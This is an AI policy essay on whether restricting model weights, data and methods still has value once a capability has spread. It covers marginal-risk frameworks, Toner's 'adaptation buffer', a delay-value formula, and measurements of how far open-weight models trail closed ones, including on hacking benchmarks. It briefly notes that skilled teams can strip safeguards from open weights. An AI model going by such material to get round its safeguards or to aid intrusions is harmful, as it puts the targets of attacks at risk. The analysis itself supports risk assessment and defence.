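# The value of restricting AI data, models and know-how that others already hold

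## What a restriction can still do after a capability has spread

Companies and governments often restrict AI technology when others already have something close to it. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, did so in 2026 with its language model GLM-5.3. Because the model could help attackers as well as defenders, the company first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings. It then opened the model to more users through an online service, and published the full model for anyone to download only when the safety evaluations were complete. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, so the company is describing its own conduct.

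Anyone could already download GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and strong models from other developers, so the wait cannot have kept capable language models away from attackers in general. At most, it kept GLM-5.3's improvements from attackers who had no other way to get them during the wait. The value of that depends on how many such attackers there are, how much harm they would do with the extra ability, and what defenders did with the time. The same questions arise when a developer leaves biological data out of a training set although much of it is public, when a laboratory guards a training method that its rivals partly know, and when a government limits the export of a model although an equally capable one may soon appear abroad.

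### What spreads, and how far

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and some code to run it. Training sets the weights, and whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests and cut off a customer. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, each of which a developer can release more or less openly. Most of the leading models that people loosely call "open source" come with their weights but without their training data.

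Publishing weights is irreversible, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A developer can take the file off its website, but users keep their copies and can pass them on. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, so waiting has some value even when nobody can yet tell how dangerous the model is.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability or knowledge from those who had it first to others. It happens in stages, and people who disagree about whether something is "already out there" often have different stages in mind. At first, others know only that the thing can be done. Then someone publishes the method, a few well-equipped groups reproduce the result, one of them puts a working version online for free, and finally someone packages it so that a novice can use it. Each step removes a different obstacle.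 Someone working from a published method still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model, while someone who downloads a free one only has to run it and get around its safeguards.

The last of these obstacles can disappear quickly. Tse and colleagues sort the users of open weights by their resources, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, through skilled developers with a single machine and professional teams, to actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the better-equipped users benefit first. But once a single professional team strips out a model's safeguards and publishes the altered version, ordinary users can download it.

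### The case that a restriction achieves little

People who expect little from further restrictions argue, for several reasons, that the restrictions will not keep the capability scarce. They do not usually deny that it is dangerous.

Closed developers have tried to stop distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic turns away customers in China. The gap between closed and open models has not grown as a result, but nobody knows whether it would have shrunk without these defences. Chinese developers have also made real improvements to their own training methods, and cutting them off from American models may push them to make more.

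A product on the market shows rivals that something can be done, so they can move people and chips to the same goal with much less risk of wasting them. DeepSeek's R1 brought long step-by-step reasoning to an open-weight model in January 2025, after OpenAI had shown it in a closed one. GLM-5.2 did something similar for coding agents, programs that carry out long programming tasks by themselves. Keeping the weights secret does nothing to prevent this kind of diffusion, and a developer can't hide the product as well if it wants to sell it.

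Capabilities can also improve without a large training run. Developers and users can improve the scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and plan of work. They can train an existing model a little further on a narrow task, or let it compute for longer on each question. An attacker who holds last year's open weights can therefore get more out of them this year. This point seems hard to answer, since it would hold even under a perfect ban on new open-weight releases.

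Finally, the sceptics say that no secret recipe exists. Researchers understand the main techniques for training and running the best models, job advertisements reveal a laboratory's plans, and collecting training data takes money and labour more than invention. On this view, a restriction delays others by a few months at best, and defenders should use that time. An estimate in months is at least compatible with the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

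This argument mostly concerns well-funded developers. It gives good reason to think that another company will soon match a new capability, but it does not show that a small group with no chips or engineers could have done so alone. Such a group depends almost entirely on a company that has caught up publishing its weights. If the few companies able to do this all held back, as Z.AI did for a while, most attackers would gain little from knowing that the capability is possible and how it is generally built. If even one publishes, the others' restraint protects hardly anyone. The sceptic expects that at least one will, and the record so far supports that view.

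### The case that something remains

A restriction that fails to stop a capability from spreading can still make it harder to obtain. Someone who cannot download a model has to train one, steal one, or trick a closed service into helping, and the service's developer may notice the attempt. Kapoor and colleagues grant that a closed developer can in theory restrict or block a malicious user, but they warn against taking the safety of closed models for granted, because their safeguards fail too. A restriction therefore adds some difficulty, but not necessarily much.

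A restriction also burdens some actors more than others. It may delay a state with its own laboratories by a few weeks, while a group without money or skill may lose the capability altogether until someone makes an easy-to-use version. It is debatable whether excluding the least able actors prevents much harm. They are the least likely to carry out a complicated attack with any tool, but some of them may be harder to deter than a government that has the same tool and a lot to lose from using it.

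A restriction can still cause delay after a capability has spread. Helen Toner, a critic of restriction, gives the most careful account of that delay's value in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner agrees that terrorist attacks using such models are a serious prospect, but she objects to the aim of preventing access indefinitely. Her objection rests on a distinction between two things that a policy can try to control.

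A frontier target covers only the most advanced systems at any given time. A fixed-capability target means keeping a set level of capability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice break into a power grid, however old that level becomes. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so few organisations can afford it and a government can hope to watch them. But the cost of matching any given level falls steeply once somebody has reached it. Toner says that a capability often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing one high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can help to build a weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears.

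To show why this differs from the control of nuclear weapons, she imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants, but later they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil holds a trace of uranium. The regime would grow more intrusive and less effective each year. The distinction also explains why export controls on chips can limit how many organisations assemble the hundreds of thousands of processors that frontier training may take, even though they cannot stop a person from stacking eight in a basement.

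Toner proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer instead of trying to prevent spread indefinitely. The buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when people already know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. Her examples of defences include help for the operators of critical infrastructure, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and stocks of protective equipment, though she says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, which is why she values the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a time. The other, which has the advantage of not taking access away from anyone, is to forecast dangerous capabilities sooner so that work on defences starts earlier.

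Toner is therefore closer to some advocates of restriction than her title suggests. She acknowledges this, noting that many of them, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two rather than a permanent ban. She also lists ways her own plan could fail. AI may advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may prove too hard in the time available. As sceptics argue about scaffolding, a new technique may also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and the buffer would then end before anyone knew it had begun. Toner does not extend her argument to the risk of people losing control of AI systems, where she doubts that adaptation would help as much.

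### Would the attacker have had it anyway?

Both camps need a way to measure what a given release adds. Kapoor and colleagues supply the framework that later writers mostly start from. They define the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that society bears because of them, compared with closed models, with older technology such as web search, or with some other reference point. An analyst works it out for one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps:

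1. Name the threat: who would do what, with which resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They work through two cases and reach opposite conclusions. The first is the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers had tools for this long before language models, and defenders use the same tools to find and repair the flaws first. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws, and they judged the marginal risk to be low. They said this judgement depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in their use, and on better models not upsetting the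 balance between attack and defence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2024 judgement should not be applied to 2026 without repeating the analysis.

The second case is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made this possible, but open image models went further because users could adapt them to a particular person and give the adapted model to people with no skill. There were documented victims, and the paper found a considerable marginal risk. It did not recommend restricting the underlying models, many of which can run on a phone or a laptop. It argued that it was too late for that, but that acting against the specially adapted models and the distribution of the images was feasible. So even when a capability has fully spread in one form, a restriction elsewhere in the chain can still prevent harm.

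Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They note that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not show marginal risk on its own. A lack of evidence for marginal risk is also not evidence that the risk is small. They acknowledge that the framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

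The fourth step passes over whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the problem of counterfactual possession in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), which analyzes whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Most of the gain from a publication goes to attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. More capable attackers gain little because they could have found the result themselves, and less capable ones gain little because they cannot use it. The zone shifts with what the researcher discloses. Only strong teams can use a bare insight, but an easy-to-use tool also helps far less capable people.

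One example is GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Students outside the company rebuilt it within months. This shows that a fairly modest team could follow a published method, but not that the propagandists and spammers OpenAI was worried about would have taken the trouble.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a researcher deciding whether to publish should ask whether the attacker would have found the knowledge anyway, but should not count it in favour of publishing that another researcher will publish anyway. If everyone in a field reasons in that second way, they all publish, and each can cite the others as justification. A commercial version of this excuse is discussed below.

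### A simple model of delay

The marginal value of a control is the harm that it prevents beyond what would be prevented without it, less what it costs. For a control that works by delay, one can write it as

$$V = \sum_i d_i h_i + B - C$$

where $d_i$ is the number of months by which the control delays actor $i$, $h_i$ is the harm to expect from that actor per month with the capability, $B$ is the later harm that people avoid thanks to defences which the delay made possible, and $C$ is the cost of the control. Counterfactual possession enters through $d_i$, which is zero for anyone who has the capability already or would get it just as soon by another route.

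Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 actors might misuse a capability, that each would do 0.001 units of harm a month with it, and that a control delays everyone who lacks it by 6 months. If nobody has it yet, the control prevents 1,000 × 6 × 0.001 = 6 units of harm. If 900 already have it, the control delays only the other 100 and prevents 0.6 units. But if those 100 are each ten times as dangerous as the rest, at 0.01 units a month, the control prevents 6 units, compared with 11.4 if the capability had not spread at all.

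| Harm saved by a 6-month delay (invented units) | Nobody has the capability yet | 900 of 1,000 already have it |
|---|---|---|
| All actors equally dangerous | 6 | 0.6 |
| The last 100 ten times as dangerous | 11.4 | 6 |

In both rows of the last column, nine-tenths of the actors have the capability, but the control has lost nine-tenths of its value in the first row and a little under half in the second. If the control costs 1 unit, it isn't worth imposing in the first row but is well worth it in the second. Its worth therefore depends on who still lacks the capability, as well as on how many already have it. The factor of ten could just as easily be reversed. If the capable and determined actors get the capability first, the remaining 100 may be a tenth as dangerous as the rest, and the saving drops to 0.06.

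The sum also assumes that harm accrues month by month, as it roughly does with fraud. But some attackers plan a single attack and will wait. A six-month delay only moves the date of that attack, so the first term of the formula includes a saving that never happens, and the delay's value depends entirely on $B$. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the attack would do 5 units of harm and has a 50 per cent chance of success. If defenders use the six months to reduce that chance to 30 per cent, the delay saves 1 unit. It saves nothing if they don't use the time, which is why Toner's buffer is an opportunity for defenders and not protection in itself.

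$B$ is easy to overestimate, because it should include only defences that the delay made possible. A repair programme that would have finished on the same day without the control adds nothing to $B$ for the steady kind of harm, since the first term already covers the months before that day. Defences also work against the 900 who already have the capability, which is a good reason to build them, but this protection counts as a benefit of the control only if defenders would not have built them without it.

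The cost $C$ includes lost benefits as well as spending on enforcement. Open weights let outside researchers study how a model works inside and check its developer's claims, and they let defenders run and adapt a model on their own computers without sending sensitive data to anyone. A restriction on weights gives up some of these benefits for as long as it lasts. For a fixed-capability target, the balance of benefits against costs also worsens over time. As the capability gets cheaper, the restriction delays fewer actors, and each for a shorter time, while enforcement has to reach more people. A control that was worthwhile in its first year may well not be in its third, so there is a case for giving it an end date when it starts.

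### The trouble with measuring from today

Measuring marginal risk always requires a baseline state of the world for comparison, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists several baselines in use, including what people can do without AI, the world at some earlier date, and the company's own previous model. Someone who stresses diffusion would naturally choose today's world, including every model that anyone can already get.

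If ten releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent over what is already out, each increase looks small, but together they raise the risk by 63 per cent, since 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63. If the risk started at 100 units, the first release would add 5 and the tenth nearly 8, though both would pass the same test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general objection that, with more models coming out every year, a baseline of existing models could let the total risk grow exponentially. Tse and colleagues, who write partly from a developer's side, accept the point and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

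Percentages can also make a small increase in risk look large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from sharks. A 63 per cent rise in a very small risk may be tolerable. A moving baseline can hide growth in risk, but judging whether that growth matters requires more than percentages.

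Competition makes the problem worse. GovAI reports that some companies' safety policies allow them to weaken their safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. When a company does this, its weaker safeguards become part of the baseline for the next company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how, if companies also count the models they expect from their rivals, each can end up behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Researchers make the same excuse when they publish because someone else will.

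The obvious remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies a fixed baseline by first estimating each step of an attack for a world without language models, largely from historical frequencies and incident reports, and then estimating how much the models add.

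But a fixed baseline date ignores what has changed since. Suppose an open-weight model with some dangerous skill has been online for a year, and a second developer is about to publish one that is equally good at it. Measured against 2023, the second release looks as bad as the first. Yet holding it back would prevent almost no harm, because anyone who wants the skill can download the first model. A 2023 baseline also leaves out defenses built since then, so it can overstate the harm that either model would do now.

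Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who is deciding. A single developer with one model to release can affect only what that model adds to the present world, which is 5 per cent in the example. A government that sets a rule for all ten releases is deciding about the 63 per cent, so it would be a mistake to judge the rule one release at a time. But no government has authority over every developer. If a rule binds six of the ten and the other four publish equivalent models anyway, the rule may have almost no effect, or it may cause a delay of some months until the four catch up.

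## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

When a developer keeps its newest model closed, anyone who needs the weights has to wait until someone publishes an equally good model. This wait is the lag, and for an attacker with no other route to the capability, it is the delay $d_i$ in the formula above. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

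### History: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own version of the full model in August, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The open version trailed OpenAI's announcement by about six months, and for the last two or three months of the staged release, anyone could download a near equivalent of the model OpenAI was withholding.

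Matching GPT-3 with an open-weight model took longer. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and sold access through an online service without publishing the weights. Meta trained a model of the same size, OPT-175B, and offered it in May 2022 to researchers who applied. In July 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, released the slightly larger BLOOM for anyone to download. The gap was therefore 26 months by size, which is a poor measure because models with the same number of weights can differ a lot in what they can do.

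Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, the Chinese developer DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 about 14 months after its March 2023 release. DeepSeek's open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, a difference that is not statistically significant. The delay was shorter than for GPT-3, even though Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as many arithmetic operations.

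### Starting and stopping the clock

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test and an open-weight model first reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview, the company's first model that reasons at length before it answers, was released on 12 September 2024 and set new highs on several tests. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed several of those scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. Measuring the lag at every five percentage points on enough tests gives enough data to draw a trend.

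It is less clear which date the 4.3-month lag belongs to. It could describe January 2025, when the open-weight model caught up, as the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model then equaled. We can calculate that kind of lag immediately, since both models exist. The 4.3 months could also describe September 2024, as the time it took for an open-weight model to equal the best closed model of that month. People deciding whether to keep a model closed want this second, forward-looking measure for today's models, but nobody can know it until the matching open-weight model comes out.

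Estimating the forward-looking lag only from the marks that open-weight models have already reached gives too low a figure. Suppose that closed models pass ten new marks in January and that by June open-weight models have reached four of them, after three months on average. Counting only those four gives a lag of three months. But the other six have already gone unmatched for five months, so the average for all ten will be more than four months and could be much more. The backward-looking figure avoids this bias by listing each completed wait under the date it ended, but it does not show a sudden jump by closed models until an open-weight model has made the same jump.

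The lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Suppose a closed model reaches 150 points in January, no closed model beats it until July, and an open-weight model reaches 150 in October. The lag is nine months counted from January, but three months counted from July, when a better closed model appeared. The longer figure seems the right one for misuse, because it shows how long people could get the capability only through a closed service. The shorter one is more useful to someone comparing competitors, because it shows how recently the open-weight model would have equalled the best model in the world.

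### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months from January 2023 to October 2025, though the lag varied widely. It temporarily disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Of the two ways to date the start of the lag, this one gives the shorter lag. The significance test shortens it further. To allow for chance in the test results, Epoch recalculated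 the index on many random resamples of them and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. Much of the difference from the four-month figure comes from the date CAISI counted from. It judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5 and measured the lag from GPT-5's release in August 2025. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6, another leading open-weight model, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the same month as V4 Pro, scored 151.6 against 150 for GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release therefore gives a lag of more than eight months on either organisation's scores.

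CAISI borrows its method from the design of school examinations, where a statistician has to estimate how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ the task's difficulty. The analysts fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas, and rescaled them so that 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro came out at 800 points and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week, at 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by more than 12, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. Eight months can therefore hide a large difference in ability when closed models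 are improving fast.

The same approach gave a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. A restriction aimed at hackers would therefore have been useful for two months less than the overall lag suggests.

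In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model's hacking skill in more detail. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 again equalled Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro equalled Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

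AISI also tested how far the models could get in attacking a simulated company network without human help. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released, so V4 Pro's lag on this test must be at least seven months. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model at the time. AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence, partly because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than well-protected real ones.

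In unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking skill had narrowed by June 2026. But the jumps in hacking skill with two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were among the largest AISI had seen, and it would not predict whether open-weight models would make similar ones. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the newest closed models in a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model, on a separate index of cybersecurity tests.

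### Two counts for OpenAI's o1

Measured by individual scores, o1-preview kept its lead over open-weight models for 4.3 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put the lead at 8.5 months in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Both counts start on 12 September 2024 and end with a version of DeepSeek's R1, but the longer count ends with a later version.

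The SemiAnalysis team divide the history of language models into three eras and choose a set of tests for each. For the reasoning era, which began with o1, the tests include problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The team set the era's best result on each test to 100, express the other results relative to it, and average them. On this composite, the original R1 was 12.1 points short. DeepSeek closed the gap on 28 May 2025, when it released an update called R1-0528.

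A model can beat another's scores on many individual tests and still have a lower average across a set of tests, which is enough to explain the extra four months. The lag also depends on which version of o1 an analyst uses. In the October 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index, o1-preview scores 134.6 and the finished o1, from December 2024, scores 140.6. R1-0528 scores 139.6, well above the preview and about level with the finished model, which was a little over five months old when R1-0528 came out.

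The best measure of the lag depends on the threat. If an attacker needs one narrow skill, the score for that skill is more relevant, and the shorter lag applies. If an attack needs many skills in sequence, as a long intrusion into a company's network does, the composite score is probably the better guide.

### Public tests flatter open-weight models

In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. These figures come from 17 benchmarks and about 110 cases in which an open-weight model caught up with a closed model's score. The gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks because developers of open-weight models train for them more than their closed rivals do, or take less care to keep the questions out of their training data.

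Developers' own reports also show a smaller gap than CAISI's tests do. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but level with an eight-month-old one on tests CAISI had fixed in advance. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

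| Score in per cent, from CAISI | Questions | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (programming) | private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking) | public | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
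| ExploitBench (hacking) | public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The mathematics test no longer separates these models because they all score close to 100. The difference is large on PortBench, but it is also large on the two hacking tests, whose questions are public, so the secrecy of test questions explains only part of the gap. Private tests are also often newer and harder, and a hard test leaves room for the better model's lead to show.

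Some errors make the lag on private tests look too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a fault in the host's set-up can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Such faults are unlikely to explain the results in the table, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented itself and first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.AI's published scores. OpenAI has also had access to questions from FrontierMath, a mathematics test that counts as private here, which may have helped its closed models reach given scores sooner.

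The lag may be longer in ordinary work than on any test, because large closed developers have more paying customers to learn from and less need to impress with benchmark results. Cloutier and colleagues say that Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. This is only one group's impression, but it fits the pattern in the private tests. An attacker using a model to run a long operation would presumably notice the same difference.

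### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues think that open-weight developers take half as long to catch up in each new era. Their first era starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Llama 3.1-405B matched in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI put it on sale. In the next era, R1-0528 took 8.5 months to match o1. They date the current era of agents from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 matched that model 4.8 months later.

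Three cases are very few for a trend, and the lags depend on where each era starts. GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on the team's own tests, and open-weight developers took six months to match it. If the last era starts with GPT-5.2, the lag falls from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving. The first case is also open to doubt. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about two months before the date SemiAnalysis gives for Llama catching up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model.

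Other series give different results. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but that difference is too small to show a change in the gap, since the 90 per cent confidence interval for the earlier period ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The institute also changed its method between the two averages.

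Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed how easily a single index can mislead. In June he fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag between open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular combined score, and the line reached zero on 3 December. He did not believe this result, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate measures from the same company, the average lag stayed almost constant at just under five months.

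On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months (93 days) behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo about six months (177 days) behind. Both figures are within the range of earlier estimates.

However, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from the end of 2026, cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine. Its reasons are that the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia and that American developers have improved their defences against distillation. This is a guess about the effect of those measures, and there is no sign of it yet in Raschka's figure of 93 days for a Chinese model. The article also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial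 Analysis index while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The lag can be short despite a difference that large if closed models have just made a big jump, but open models may then take longer to catch up.

The evidence is too mixed to plan on the gap either vanishing or widening. In the published 2026 figures for hacking, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months, so a government that needs a year to repair critical systems can't count on closed weights alone to give it enough time.

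All of these lags are counted from a closed model's release, although its developer has had the model for longer. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. DeepSeek needed another 14 months after the release to match it, so the capability existed for about 21 months before it was available in open weights. Defenders could have used the first seven of those months only if OpenAI had told them what was coming or let them try the model.

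The lag between open-weight and closed models reflects everything that currently slows followers down, including secret weights, scarce chips and the ordinary time it takes to build a model, so it doesn't measure the effect of any one control. If a new rule lengthens the lag from six months to seven, the rule contributes one month to $d_i$.

### Why a given capability keeps getting cheaper

Toner objects to fixed-capability targets because a given capability gets cheaper so quickly. The cost of training a model to a given level is the number of arithmetic operations needed times the price of each. Chip makers lower the price, and researchers find methods that need fewer operations or make better use of the chips. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, is one method that makes better use of chips. Earlier designs read text one word at a time, which left many processors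 idle. A transformer can work on all the words of a training passage at once, so a laboratory could train a much larger model on the same chips.

Suppose, using invented figures, that better chips and methods together cut the cost of training a model by three quarters each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $25 million in a year and about $1.6 million in three years. Only a few companies could afford to train it today, but in three years a moderately rich criminal group might be able to.

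Epoch AI's estimates show a fall in the number of training operations needed to reach a given score. In June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, which had almost the same score and had needed about a seventh of the operations. Later Epoch AI figures suggest that the fall has continued. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148. GPT-5 had scored 150 about half a year earlier with roughly 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5, and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 with roughly 86 times as many. Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its chips less efficiently than others. The totals also leave out failed experiments and whatever a later developer learned from the outputs of earlier models, so they understate the computation a newcomer would have needed to do it alone.

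Running a capable model has also become cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Part of the difference comes from comparing a new open-weight model with an older, expensive closed one. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap closed model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Closed developers are therefore also cutting the price of a given capability, but they can still refuse to serve a customer.

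Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of this falling cost. Through the access effect, more people can afford to train a model of a given level, and through the performance effect, everyone gets a better model from the computing power they already have. In the invented example, a laboratory with $25 million can next year train a model that costs $100 million now, and a company with $1 billion can train one that would now cost $4 billion.

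The company with the most computing power can therefore stay ahead even as each capability it develops first spreads to others. The lag can stay at about half a year for a long time, although no particular skill remains exclusive for much longer than that. A steady lag may be enough if the goal is to stay ahead at the frontier, but if the goal is to keep a specific capability from others, the lag only delays them. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest investors in computing power to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. They want those companies to test for such capabilities and share their findings with governments before access widens.

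## Claude Mythos: limited access to give defenders time

In April 2026 Anthropic did roughly what Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend. It had trained a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a system or crash it. On 7 April it announced that it would give the model to selected defenders and had no plans to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million of free use for all of them and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

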